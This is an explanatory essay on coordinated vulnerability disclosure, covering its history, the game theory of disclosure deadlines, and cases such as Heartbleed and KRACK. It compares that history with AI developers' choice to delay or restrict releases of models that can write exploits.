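# Shared cyber-defence among software vendors and AI developers: does competition undermine collective restraint?

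## What has to be coordinated, and who has to agree?

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means reporting a software vulnerability privately to the people who can fix it and publishing the details later. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the software should forbid, such as reading another person's files or taking control of a machine. The practice depends on restraint by whoever finds the flaw, who could publish at once but waits so that a fix can reach users before attackers learn where to look.

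Companies that train AI models now face a similar question. Their models can find many flaws and write exploits, which are working methods or programs that take advantage of a flaw. An AI developer, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, can sell such a model to everyone immediately, or hold it back for a while and let defenders use it first. AI developers compete for the same customers, as do many software vendors, the companies that make and maintain software or hardware for others. Whether competitors can hold back together depends on what each gives up by waiting and what a rival gains by going ahead.

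### The life of a vulnerability

In a hypothetical case, a small open-source project maintains a library (reusable code) that opens image files. A phone maker, a browser company and a manufacturer of hospital scanners all use it in their products. On 1 March, an independent researcher notices that a malformed image makes the library write past the end of its reserved memory, and that an attacker could use a carefully built image to run commands on any device that opened it. The flaw is a zero-day, meaning that attackers who know of it can use it before a fix exists.

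The next steps follow the stages in *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, a handbook from CERT/CC, a vulnerability-coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. On 3 March the researcher reports the flaw to the project's two maintainers, who look after the code in their spare time, and sets a disclosure deadline, the date on which the details will come out whether or not a fix exists. The maintainers spend a week confirming the flaw and deciding to put it ahead of their other work. By mid-April they have a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw. The three manufacturers still have to build the patch into their products and test it, so everyone involved agrees to an embargo, keeping the flaw secret until 1 June. On that day they all ship updates and publish an advisory, and the flaw gets a CVE record, a numbered entry in the public international list of disclosed vulnerabilities.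 Most of the phones update themselves within a fortnight. The hospitals wait for a maintenance window, and a year later some of the scanners still run the old code.

An attacker can get ahead of the defenders at almost every stage. In March and April, someone else may find the same mistake; CERT/CC treats such rediscovery as an ordinary complication. During the embargo, four organisations know about the mistake, and a leak becomes more likely with each party that joins and each week that passes. If there are signs of real attacks, CERT/CC usually advises publishing sooner.

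A patch can reveal the flaw it fixes. Anyone who has the old and new versions of a program can compare them and work back to the mistake, a technique called patch diffing. Open-source code makes this easier because the change itself is public. *PoCEvolve* (2026), a paper on generating exploits from patches, notes that fixes frequently precede public disclosure, sometimes by a long time. If the maintainers in the invented case put their fix into the public code in mid-April, an attacker who reads it has six weeks before the hospitals know there is something to install.

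That used to matter less, because patch diffing was slow work for a few experts, which gave defenders weeks to respond. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) notes that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's patch. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, gave the company's models recent Firefox patches to study. The strongest model produced its first working exploit in just under an hour, for a flaw whose fix had become public 18 days before the corrected browser shipped. The test covered only the browser's JavaScript engine, without the other defences of a full browser, and an attacker would still have to deliver the exploit to a victim.

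Patch installation has not sped up to match. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports that Verizon's annual breach study, covering the year to October 2025, put the median time to fully patch a vulnerability at 43 days, up from 32 the year before. The organisations studied had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those that attackers are known to use. *CyberBinGym* (2026) notes that some critical systems go without an available patch for months or years.

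Attackers often do not need a patch to learn of a flaw. Google's threat analysts found that the average time from a patch to the first exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus 1 day in 2024 (Help Net Security, *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*). The estimate for 2025 is minus 7 days, which Kutscher (2026) interprets in *M-Trends 2026* as a sign that exploitation routinely begins before a patch exists. These averages include only exploited flaws, so they do not describe the typical flaw. Keeping quiet about exploited flaws does not protect anyone from the attackers who already know about them, and only limits how many others start exploiting them.

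### The parties

Software vendors write the fixes for their own products and choose when to ship them. Open-source maintainers do the same for their projects, often without pay, and vendors build the maintainers' code into products they sell. Independent researchers find many of the flaws and decide whether to report, publish or sell them. When a flaw affects many products, a coordinator such as CERT/CC may pass information among these groups.

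The hospital in the invented case is what CERT/CC calls a deployer, an organisation that must install the patch. Deployers carry most of the risk but are only sometimes included in the discussion before publication.

AI developers are newcomers with two roles. They use their own models to find flaws in other people's code on a very large scale, and they supply models that others, including attackers, can use to do the same. One company can hold several positions. Google, for example, makes a browser and an operating system, trains AI models, and owns Mandiant, the security firm behind *M-Trends*.

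Governments are involved in both defence and attack. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps the list of known exploited flaws, which held more than 1,500 entries in February 2026. Groups with ties to states also break into systems. CyberScoop reports that in the Verizon study, financially motivated criminals accounted for 88% of breaches and state-affiliated espionage for the rest. No attacker will sign an agreement to wait, so restraint by everyone else helps only while attackers lack the information or tool being withheld.

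### Three forms of restraint

Someone who finds a software flaw can delay publishing it. An AI developer can delay releasing a model, so that nobody outside the company has it, or can restrict who may use the model or its strongest cyber abilities (a restricted release). All three are meant to give defenders a head start, a period in which they have something that attackers lack, but they burden different people.

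Delaying publication disadvantages the researcher, who receives credit and payment later and may lose them to another finder. Users who don't know about the flaw can't switch off the faulty feature or watch for attacks. The vendor gains time and avoids embarrassment. Users also benefit from the delay if the vendor uses it to write a patch and attackers have not already found the flaw. If the vendor does nothing with the report, the delay only harms its customers, which is why researchers began to set deadlines.

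When a developer delays a model, the loss falls mainly on the developer. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes what a company may lose by coming second: market share, customers who will not switch later, and priority access to scarce talent, data and hardware. It adds that being first is not certain to be an advantage, since a latecomer can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Customers also go without the model's ordinary uses during the delay. The benefit goes to everyone who runs software, most of whom pay the developer nothing, and some of whom are its rivals' customers. Economists call such a benefit a positive externality and expect companies to supply too little of it. A delay also does not fix any flaws by itself. Until the model is released, only the developer's staff can use it to look for flaws, and outside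 defenders get no practice with it.

A restricted release addresses that last problem by letting chosen defenders start work. The developer still gives up most of its sales and may also pay for the defenders' use. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits when it gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026, according to its programme announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026). The chosen organisations gain protection, and those that sell security products may also gain a commercial edge. Other defenders go without the model, and a small software company may need it more than a large one.

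Maintainers have more work to do when other people use AI to find flaws in their software. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, quotes Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, on spending hours a day on security reports, many of them now very good. People found these flaws with models already on sale, so withholding one model would not have stopped the reports. Willison, a programmer without access to Mythos, still thought restricting it was a reasonable trade-off to give trusted teams more time.

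A single party can undo any of the three. One leak ends an embargo, and one rival selling an equally capable model to anyone ends the head start that another developer's delay or restriction provided. Everyone who holds the secret or the capability therefore has to agree. That may be only the finder and a few vendors for a flaw, but for a model it is every developer near the frontier.

### Gaining by defecting, and waiting for assurance

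Askell and colleagues define a collective action problem as a situation in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, yet each believes it is better off not cooperating, which game theorists call defecting. Here, cooperating means holding back a release and defecting means going ahead with it. Companies that cooperate in this way still compete over everything else.

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt can differ by a single payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two prisoners gets a better deal by confessing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had kept silent. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. The table replaces the prisoners and hunters with two AI developers, A and B, and gives A's payoff in each case. The stag-hunt payoffs come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's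 *Prisoner's Dilemma*, and the prisoner's dilemma column changes one of them.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 4 | 4 |
| A waits, B releases | 0 | 0 |
| A releases, B waits | 5 | 3 |
| Both release | 3 | 3 |

A developer that waits alone does worst in both games. It loses customers, and the public loses the protection anyway, because the rival's model is on sale. The games differ in what a developer gets by releasing while the other waits. If that is worth 5, A should release whatever B does, because A gets 5 rather than 4 if B waits, and 3 rather than 0 if B releases. B reasons in the same way, so both get 3 when they could have had 4. If releasing alone is worth only 3, A's best choice depends on how likely B is to wait. If that probability is *p*, waiting is worth 4*p* to A on average and releasing is worth 3, so A waits only if *p* is above three quarters.

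The remedies therefore differ. In the stag hunt, good information may be enough, such as a public commitment that others can check or a record of having waited before. In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise changes nothing unless something also changes the payoffs, such as a fine, liability for damage, or customers who punish a careless release. Developers' repeated model releases can have some of the same effect. Askell and colleagues note that the prospect of later retaliation or reciprocity can make a repeated prisoner's dilemma resemble a stag hunt.

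Assurance gets harder as the number of rivals grows. Suppose that waiting is worthwhile for A only if all three of its rivals wait, and that A is 90% sure of each of them independently. The chance that all three wait is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, just under the three quarters A needs. A therefore releases, even though it trusts each rival and would have preferred to wait.

Real developers have more than two options. They can wait for a week or a year, and open a model to fifty organisations or five thousand. Askell and colleagues admit that their theoretical model leaves out this range of choices, as well as the difficulty of telling whether a company has kept its word. Which of the two games AI developers are in is a question of fact. It depends on what a developer gains and loses by releasing alone, and the answer may differ from one developer to the next.

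### Why the question became pressing in April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software would use it for defence. About 150 more joined in June. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills, and an attacker needs both. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) later confirmed that exploitation was the larger worry. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a test on known Firefox flaws, Anthropic's previous model produced a working exploit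 twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. These are Anthropic's own figures, but the UK's AI Security Institute also found a step up over earlier models in separate tests, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. More than 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unpatched on the day of the announcement. Anthropic planned to let defenders start on the most important systems before comparable models became widely available, but it could not control that timing alone. The timing depended on how long another developer took to match the model (the catch-up time) and on whether that developer then chose to wait as well.

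## How did rival software vendors come to accept common disclosure rules?

In the 1990s, software vendors generally wanted researchers to keep quiet about flaws in their products, and nothing obliged vendors to fix flaws reported privately. CERT/CC began work in 1988 with US defence funding, after the Morris worm, a self-copying program, crippled thousands of computers. It passed reports to vendors and published an advisory once a fix existed, but set no deadline for fixes. Researchers whose reports went unanswered started posting full details, often with exploits, on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which opened in 1993. They called this full disclosure, and argued that users cannot defend themselves against flaws they have not heard of and that vendors have little reason to spend money fixing flaws hidden from their customers.

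Some vendors used legal threats or lawsuits against researchers. In 2002 Hewlett-Packard threatened the research group SnoSoft under US copyright law after a member published an exploit for an HP operating system. In 2005 Cisco went to court to stop the researcher Michael Lynn from repeating a conference talk about its routers. HP soon backed down, and copies of Lynn's slides spread online anyway.

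### Deadlines replace silence

Two policies from 2000 gave vendors time to respond to a reported flaw before its details were published. A researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy wrote the RFPolicy, which gave a vendor five working days to answer a report. If the vendor answered and kept in touch, the researcher would withhold the details while work continued. Otherwise the researcher would publish them. In October of that year, CERT/CC announced that it would normally publish 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. Neither policy had legal force, but vendors now knew in advance that if they ignored a report, the flaw would probably be made public.

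Agreeing on how long to wait before disclosure took longer. eWeek's *Coming Clean on Patches*, from the early 2000s, describes a custom of staying quiet about a flaw until a patch was available, usually for at least 30 days. It also reports that a prominent security expert had just announced a limit of one week. Software companies objected that this would expose users to needless risk, but many of their customers disagreed. In a survey by the research firm Hurwitz Group, 67% of chief information officers and security professionals favoured disclosure immediately or within a week of discovery.

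Meanwhile, Microsoft, followed soon afterwards by Oracle and Adobe, began releasing patches on predictable dates to make installing them easier, according to *Monthly Patch Release Schedules*. A vendor with one release day a month may hold a finished patch for weeks, and this later brought Microsoft's schedule into conflict with Google's.

Microsoft called its preferred practice "responsible disclosure", which implied that anyone who published early was irresponsible. In June 2010 a Google engineer, Tavis Ormandy, published a Windows flaw five days after reporting it, and Google's security team then argued publicly for deadlines on fixes. In July Microsoft replaced "responsible" with "coordinated". The new name was less insulting to researchers who disagreed, though Microsoft still expected them to wait for the fix unless attacks had begun. Two voluntary international standards followed.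 ISO/IEC 30111 (2013) covers how a vendor handles a report internally, and ISO/IEC 29147 (2014) covers how it receives reports and publishes advisories. Neither sets a common deadline.

Bug bounties, which are payments for reported flaws, gave finders a reason to cooperate. Netscape offered them for its browser in 1995. The Zero Day Initiative, launched in 2005, buys flaws from independent researchers and passes them to the vendors. Google started a programme in 2010 and Microsoft in 2013. But HD Moore, then chief security officer at the security firm Rapid7, said in Dark Reading's *Coordinated disclosure, bug bounties help speed patches* that fixes were arriving more slowly because so many finders were "playing along with the vendors". Moore thought the 20% of cases outside this cooperation still put enough pressure on vendors.

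### Google's 90-day deadline

In July 2014 Google set up Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days in widely used products, including those of Google's competitors. For over a decade, Google's researchers had let vendors decide when to disclose flaws. Project Zero (2019) says that many fixes took more than six months and that some never came. The new team gave every vendor 90 days to fix a flaw and published any that remained unfixed after that.

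Within months the team had published unfixed flaws in Microsoft and Apple products, as MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reports. Google reportedly refused to wait two more days for a patch Microsoft was about to release for one of them, according to Threatpost's *Google Adds Grace Period to Disclosure Policy*. Critics said publishing the details gave vital information to more attackers. Google replied that deadlines were already standard practice and cited CERT/CC, Yahoo and the Zero Day Initiative as precedents, as Middlebury's *Google updates disclosure policy after Windows, OS X zero-day controversy* (2015) notes.

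Google also relaxed its deadlines. In February 2015 it moved those that fell on weekends or US public holidays to the next working day, and it added a 14-day grace period for any vendor that named a patch release date falling within that period. Willis (2020), writing for Project Zero, says the grace period came out of discussions with vendors.

Later revisions allowed for the time users need to install a patch. At first Project Zero published details of a vulnerability as soon as a fix was out. In January 2020 it began waiting the full 90 days even if the vendor finished early. In April 2021, after consulting the vendors that received most of its reports (Willis, 2021), it set separate periods for writing and installing a patch, creating the 90+30 rule. Installation can take days or weeks in complex corporate networks, according to The Record's *Google's Project Zero updates vulnerability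 disclosure rules to add patch cushion*. The table shows the cases in Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, with day 0 as the day of the report.

| What the vendor does | When the details appear |
|---|---|
| Ships a patch on day 47 | Day 77 |
| Ships a patch on day 83 | Day 113 |
| Asks for grace and ships by day 104 | Day 120 |
| Has no patch by day 90 and no grace period | Day 90 |

If a vendor releases a fix on day 90, the flaw's details stay secret for another 30 days while customers install it. A vendor that needs until day 105 leaves its customers exposed for 15 days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor has only seven days to release a fix, with a three-day grace period. Customers still get the 30 days for installation if the vendor meets that deadline.

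Project Zero planned to tighten the rule to 84+28 days in 2022 and eventually to something close to 60+30, according to ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws*. The team has kept 90+30 instead.

On 29 July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of another way to put pressure on vendors. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it now publishes the name of the vendor or project, the affected product, the date of the report and the date on which the 90-day deadline expires. Willis says the aim is to reduce a delay between companies. When a chip maker fixes its driver, the phone makers that use the chip still have to build the fix into their own products, and they may not know that it exists. The early notice is meant to prompt them to ask. Because it contains no technical details, Willis expects that it won't materially help attackers, but he concedes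 that it may bring unwelcome attention to vendors that have nobody downstream to warn. Big Sleep, a joint project of Google DeepMind and Project Zero, adopted the same trial for its own reports.

### How often vendors meet the deadline

As of 29 July 2025, Project Zero had counted 2,131 flaws with a 90-day deadline and published 95 of them without a patch, so it puts compliance over the team's lifetime at 95.5%. Since the grace period began in February 2015, compliance has been 96.9% of 1,927 flaws. Vendors fixed 1,629 of these within 90 days and 238 in the grace period, and Project Zero published the remaining 60 without a patch.

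The 14-day grace period accounts for much of that record. Vendors fixed only 84.5% of the flaws within the original 90 days. That is almost the same as the 85% that Google (2015) reported when it introduced the grace period, although Google's figure covered only bugs that vendors had already fixed. Google also claimed 95% for bugs filed and fixed after 1 October 2014, but that figure was biased in the vendors' favour because it could not include bugs that took more than about 135 days to fix.

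Vendors were also improving their security work for other reasons, so high compliance does not prove that the deadline caused it. The before-and-after evidence comes from Project Zero itself, which says that one vendor responded 40% faster over seven years of reports on the same product and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates in response to the policy. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors prioritized its reports over others that had no deadline, so part of the gain may have come from handling other finders' reports more slowly.

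Publishing an unfixed flaw could still harm users. Project Zero argues that a typical report describes only one link in a chain of flaws, and that an attacker able to build the rest could usually attack by another route. This argument assumes that exploits are hard to write, which AI models have made less true. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* offers evidence against a related claim, that releasing exploit code early prompts users to patch. Organisations fixed flaws about 10 days more slowly on average when the exploit came out first. Attack activity was also nearly 15 times as high for exploited flaws with public code as for those without it. These are correlations, and they concern working exploit code more than written reports, but they suggest that putting pressure on a vendor does not automatically make users install its patches sooner.

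### Was it fair for a competitor to set the rules?

The security writer Bruce Schneier welcomes the pressure on vendors but objects to it coming from Google. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), he argues that Google is not neutral, because it benefits when its findings reduce confidence in competitors' products. He adds that an early notice with no indication of severity could cause needless panic. Martijn Grooten had earlier written in Virus Bulletin (2015) that he was uncomfortable with Google "unilaterally deciding what's best for the Internet".

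Project Zero's main answer to the suspicion that it favours Google is that it treats Google like other vendors. It reports flaws in Chrome and Android through the channels an outsider would use. It also refuses to give Google's product teams early access to its reports on other companies' software, even where Google relies on that software. A reader of Schneier's blog pointed out that half the flaws then listed under the 2025 trial were in Google products.

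Even with equal deadlines, the team could in principle examine a rival's code more closely than Google's. Google could also show favouritism in granting extensions. It had extended the deadline in ten of 2,103 cases, and the beneficiaries included its rivals Apple and Microsoft. Four of the extensions covered flaws that let an attacker take over Samsung's Exynos modems across the internet. Google's own Pixel phones also used those modems, which makes that decision harder to see as disinterested, though publication would have endangered Samsung's customers just as much.

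Rivals also had some influence over the policy. They had no vote, but they could win changes by showing where a rule produced silly results, such as publication two days before a scheduled patch. Grooten (2015), in *Google relaxes disclosure policy following criticism*, judged the grace period a reasonable concession that preserved the essential message that vendors must patch quickly or someone will exploit the flaw.

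### Why a deadline can beat both secrecy and immediate publication

Economists had made a case for disclosure deadlines before Google adopted one. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a vendor that chooses when to release a patch and a public-interest body, such as CERT/CC, that chooses how long to keep the flaw secret.

A patch released on date *t* costs the vendor *C*(*t*), which falls as *t* grows because rushing is expensive. If the disclosure deadline is *T*, users lose *L*(*t*, *T*) to attackers before the patch arrives. They lose a little each day while the flaw is secret, since some attackers find it themselves, and much more each day once it is public. The vendor bears only a fraction λ of those losses, through lost custom and reputation. It therefore chooses *t* to minimise *C* + λ*L*, whereas the best date for society minimises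 *C* + *L*. Because λ is below one, a vendor left alone releases the patch later than that.

To illustrate how a deadline helps, suppose a patch finished on day *t* costs the vendor 3,600/*t*, users lose 1 a day while the flaw is secret and 16 a day once it is public, and the vendor bears a quarter of their losses.

| Deadline | Vendor patches on | Cost of patching | Users' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
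| Publish at once | Day 30 | 120 | 480 | 600 |
| Day 30 | Day 30 | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Day 60 | Day 60 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Day 90 | Day 90 | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| Never publish | Day 120 | 30 | 120 | 150 |

If a flaw is published immediately, the vendor patches it quickly, but users are exposed for the month the patch takes. If the flaw is kept secret permanently, users avoid that exposure, but the vendor takes until day 120 to patch it. With a 60-day deadline, the vendor finishes just in time, because each day past the deadline would add 4 to its losses from attacks, compared with 0.25 a day under secrecy, and save it less than 1 in patching costs. The threat of publication is enough to get the flaw fixed, so nobody actually publishes it unfixed.

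The disclosure deadline should be short if attackers already use a flaw, because secrecy then protects few people. This is the reasoning behind a seven-day limit for such cases. The deadline should be longer if the patch is hard to write. A deadline that the vendor cannot meet is the worst kind, because it exposes users without speeding up the patch. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* adds the users' decision whether to install an update and treats the update itself as a disclosure. In that model, disclosure can be the best policy only when attackers can search for new zero-days cheaply. If searching is expensive, the update may give attackers information they would otherwise have lacked.

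### Does disclosure speed up patching?

Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang tested the vendor's side of the argument in a 2010 study of flaws from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus. They found that disclosure made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment.

The raw data can give the opposite impression. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) plotted data the researchers had released for 2001 to 2003 and found that publicly disclosed flaws stayed unpatched for longer than privately reported ones. The post suggests this is because finders tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fix those first. A fair comparison therefore has to account for how severe the flaws are.

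The post then concluded from a statistical model that patches for privately reported flaws took about 35% longer, with a larger gap for minor flaws than for severe ones. That conclusion looks mistaken. The model estimates the chance that a patch arrives on a given day, so its positive average coefficient for private reports implies faster patching. The model also explained little of the variation. The case that disclosure speeds patching therefore depends on the original study, which describes vendors of more than twenty years ago.

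### Do vendors patch faster when rivals share the flaw?

Another study by members of the same group addresses competition directly. Many products can contain the same flaw, as in the earlier hypothetical case of the image library used in phones, browsers and hospital scanners. Because the number of affected vendors varies from flaw to flaw, the researchers could test whether vendors acted faster when more of them shared a flaw. Their data covered a wide range of software from 2000 to 2003.

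*Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005) separated two pressures on vendors whose products share a flaw. If a browser company patches first, attackers can study its patch and go after a scanner with the same flaw, so the scanner maker has to hurry even though it sells nothing to the browser's users. If two browser companies share the flaw, customers can also compare them and punish the slower one. The paper estimated that the threat of disclosure by another affected vendor brought a patch forward by about 24 days, and direct competition by 52 days on average. Vendors with more sales to protect were also faster, by about 2.5 days for each 10% of extra sales. The published version, *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010), again found that both rivals and non-rivals affected patch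 timing.

In these cases, competition helped users get a patch sooner, partly because it was dangerous for a vendor to be last. But the same pressure can lead a vendor to break a group's agreement to wait and release its fix early, which may expose the customers of vendors still working on theirs.

More rivals are not always better, either. Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, examined 586 web browser flaws from 2007 to 2016. Browsers are free, so their makers compete on quality and earn money mainly from advertising and search. In Jo's model users divide among browsers in proportion to their relative security, and each company's best level of security is

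*s* = √((1 − *B*) × (*n* − 1)/*n*² × *a*/*φ*)

where *n* is the number of companies, *B* the share of users who never switch, *a* the revenue per user and *φ* the cost of security. A monopolist invests nothing, because its users have nowhere to go. Investment per company is highest with two companies and falls as more enter, since each has a smaller share to win. With ten companies, each invests 40% less than each of two would.

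The browser data broadly fitted the model. Vendors patched faster when the market was more concentrated, but this advantage shrank when one company became too dominant. *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024) reports the same pattern for 2009 to 2018. Arora and colleagues compared flaws by how many vendors shared them, while Jo compared a single market at different levels of concentration. Both sets of findings are consistent with the view that a serious rival improves patching, but they don't support the rule that more competition means more security.

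### Why the norm held without a binding agreement

A disclosure deadline can work even if vendors do not trust one another. In the stag hunt, a developer waits only if it is confident that its rivals will wait too. A vendor facing a deadline can ignore what its rivals intend, because the finder alone can penalise delay by publishing the flaw. Project Zero needed no vote, court or treaty to do this, and no vendor could veto it. Its refusal to wait two days for Microsoft looked petty, but it showed other vendors that Project Zero would enforce its deadlines.

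Public dates made the threat to publish more credible and harder to abuse. Anyone could work out when a report was due, and the team's public tracker labelled each missed deadline and each use of the grace period. If Google had quietly given its own products longer, outsiders could have used these records to challenge it.

Repeated dealings between Project Zero and vendors softened the arrangement. A vendor that received dozens of reports had reason to build a faster process, and Project Zero had reason to keep the vendor's cooperation for the next report. Both could learn from cases that went badly and change the terms, as they did in 2015 and 2021. Other research teams copied the rules. According to ITPro, several teams, including Facebook's, adopted similar ones in 2020.

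Disclosure is simplest with one finder and one vendor. By default, Project Zero declines requests to share its reports with other affected organisations, because it has seen embargoes lead to leaks, slower patches and arbitrary choices about whom to include. It made an exception for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the processors of several competing manufacturers, and extended the disclosure deadline to 216 days.

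## How did rivals cooperate when one flaw or attacker threatened them all?

When one flaw affects many companies' products, whoever finds it can't settle the timing of disclosure just by setting a deadline. A patch can reveal the flaw, so the quick vendors have to wait for the slow ones or leave the slow vendors' users exposed. Manion (2018), who managed vulnerability analysis at CERT/CC, told the US Senate in *Written Testimony of Art Manion* that disclosure between one researcher and one vendor was largely a solved problem, but disclosure among many vendors was not.

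Rivals have still managed to keep some dangerous secrets together. The table compares four cases.

| Flaw | Who knew early | Who learned late | How long the secret held | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNS, 2008 | The main makers of DNS software, CERT/CC and some US government staff | Most network operators and security researchers | 14 weeks from the first joint meeting to the patch, then 13 days | A company in on the secret confirmed an outsider's guess |
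| Heartbleed, 2014 | Google, OpenSSL, Cloudflare, Akamai and Facebook | Amazon Web Services, Yahoo, Cisco and Juniper | About 17 days | A second finder reported it and OpenSSL published two days early |
| KRACK, 2017 | Vendors whose products the finder had tested, then many more | Wi-Fi users | About three months | On the agreed date, though OpenBSD had already patched |
| Spectre and Meltdown, 2017–18 | Chip makers and the largest system and cloud companies | Smaller cloud companies, Debian, CERT/CC and the US government | About seven months | Clues in public code forced publication six days early |

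### A joint patch day for DNS

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a name, such as a bank's web address, into a computer's numerical address. A server looking up a name accepts a reply if it carries the right transaction number, one of only 65,536. An attacker could forge a reply by guessing that number, but a wrong guess used to mean a long wait before the next try. According to *Responsible Disclosure* (Faber, 2008), a CERT case study, the researcher Dan Kaminsky found in early 2008 that asking about random names removed the wait. A successful attacker could send the bank's customers to a fake site. The interim fix made servers send each query from an unpredictable port, or numbered channel. Attackers then also had to guess the port, out of about 16,000, raising the number of combinations to roughly a billion.

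Kaminsky told a few vendors about the flaw, and on 31 March engineers from competing companies met at Microsoft's campus. O'Connor (2008), a Microsoft manager who attended, says the organisers chose a date just after a security conference so that the right experts could come. US government staff also took part, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet*. The group agreed on the fix, a joint patch date of 8 July, and a further month of silence before Kaminsky presented the details at a conference on 7 August. CERT then contacted about 150 vendors in two rounds. It first asked only who had written their own DNS software, and sent the technical details in the second round.

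The vendors kept to the patch date, but the planned month of silence afterwards lasted only 13 days. Security researchers criticised Kaminsky for publicising a flaw without the details needed to check it, as McMillan (2008) reported in *Hackers gang up on Kaminsky over DNS*. Kaminsky shared the details with a few experts to restore his credibility, according to Bitdefender's *On The Cost of 5 Minutes Of Fame*. On 21 July another researcher, Thomas Dullien, published a close but incomplete guess at the flaw. Matasano, a security firm that Kaminsky had briefed, then posted the full explanation on its blog. It soon withdrew the post, but feed readers had already copied it, as natron (2008) noted the same day in *Kaminsky's DNS Issue Leaked?*. A public exploit followed on 23 July, and Faber dates the first confirmed attacks to 30 July.

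Dullien argued that the embargo had given nobody extra time, because attackers could work out the flaw as well as he could (quoted in Nichols (2008), *Major DNS flaw revealed*). Kaminsky (2008), in *Black Ops 2008*, partly conceded the point, saying that the first outsider to find the flaw needed about two days. But most of those who worked it out kept quiet, and many users patched in the meantime. In Faber's sample of home users, the vulnerable share fell from 70% to 47% over the first weekend. The share of vulnerable servers fell more slowly, from 62% to 25% in a month, so the leak came while many operators were still patching. Faber judged that the planned 30 days would have been enough and that the long private phase before the patch had added little risk.

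### Heartbleed and the companies that fixed themselves first

OpenSSL is a free library that many websites and devices use to encrypt traffic. Its Heartbleed flaw let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory, which could contain passwords or encryption keys. Google found the flaw on or before 21 March 2014 and told OpenSSL on 1 April, according to *Heartbleed Disclosure Timeline Revealed*, bennyboy64's summary of a Sydney Morning Herald investigation. Codenomicon, a Finnish testing firm, found it independently on 3 April.

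Google, Akamai, Facebook and Cloudflare patched their own systems before the Heartbleed flaw became public, according to an analysis by the security company Secunia in Information Security Buzz. Slashdot's *Heartbleed Sparks 'Responsible' Disclosure Debate* lists Amazon Web Services, Twitter, Yahoo and the router makers Cisco and Juniper as companies that had no warning. The Illawarra Mercury quoted experts who accused Google of selfishly keeping the flaw from rivals.

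No one coordinated the group. A Debian developer on a public mailing list thought it normal for people close to OpenSSL to know first, but complained about the lack of coordination with others (Openwall, 2014). Even the participants could not establish who had told whom. One message on the list said that Cloudflare credited its early warning to Codenomicon or Finland's national cyber security centre (Openwall, 2014). The centre replied that Codenomicon had told only the centre, which had told only OpenSSL (Openwall, 2014).

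The Finnish centre passed Codenomicon's report to OpenSSL on 7 April, and OpenSSL disclosed the flaw that day instead of waiting until 9 April as planned. Two parties had found the flaw independently within weeks, which suggested that attackers might have found it too. Jussi Eronen of the Finnish centre disagreed with the decision and thought that keeping the flaw secret for longer would have reduced users' exposure. A longer delay would have helped if the time had been used to warn more operators, but it would also have prolonged the advantage of companies that had already patched.

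### Did OpenBSD break the KRACK embargo?

KRACK was a flaw in WPA2, the standard that protects most Wi-Fi connections. In mid-July 2017, Mathy Vanhoef, who found the flaw, told the makers of the products he had tested. He realised from their replies that the standard itself was at fault, so he brought in CERT/CC, which notified many more vendors on 28 August. Publication of the flaw moved from around the end of August to 16 October.

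OpenBSD, an open-source operating system, had its fix ready long before that. Its leader, Theo de Raadt, objected that withholding a finished fix for a month discouraged volunteers, and Vanhoef let the project release it without saying what it was for. Vanhoef later called this a bad decision because others could have found the flaw by studying the patch, according to an explanation quoted on the mailing list of NYC*BUG (2017), a New York user group. He said OpenBSD would receive future reports closer to the end of an embargo.

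OpenBSD released its KRACK patch on 30 August. Fichtner (2017), in *OpenBSD Repremianded for Patching Krack Attacks Vunerability*, pointed out that this was the original deadline, so it was odd to call the patch a special favour.

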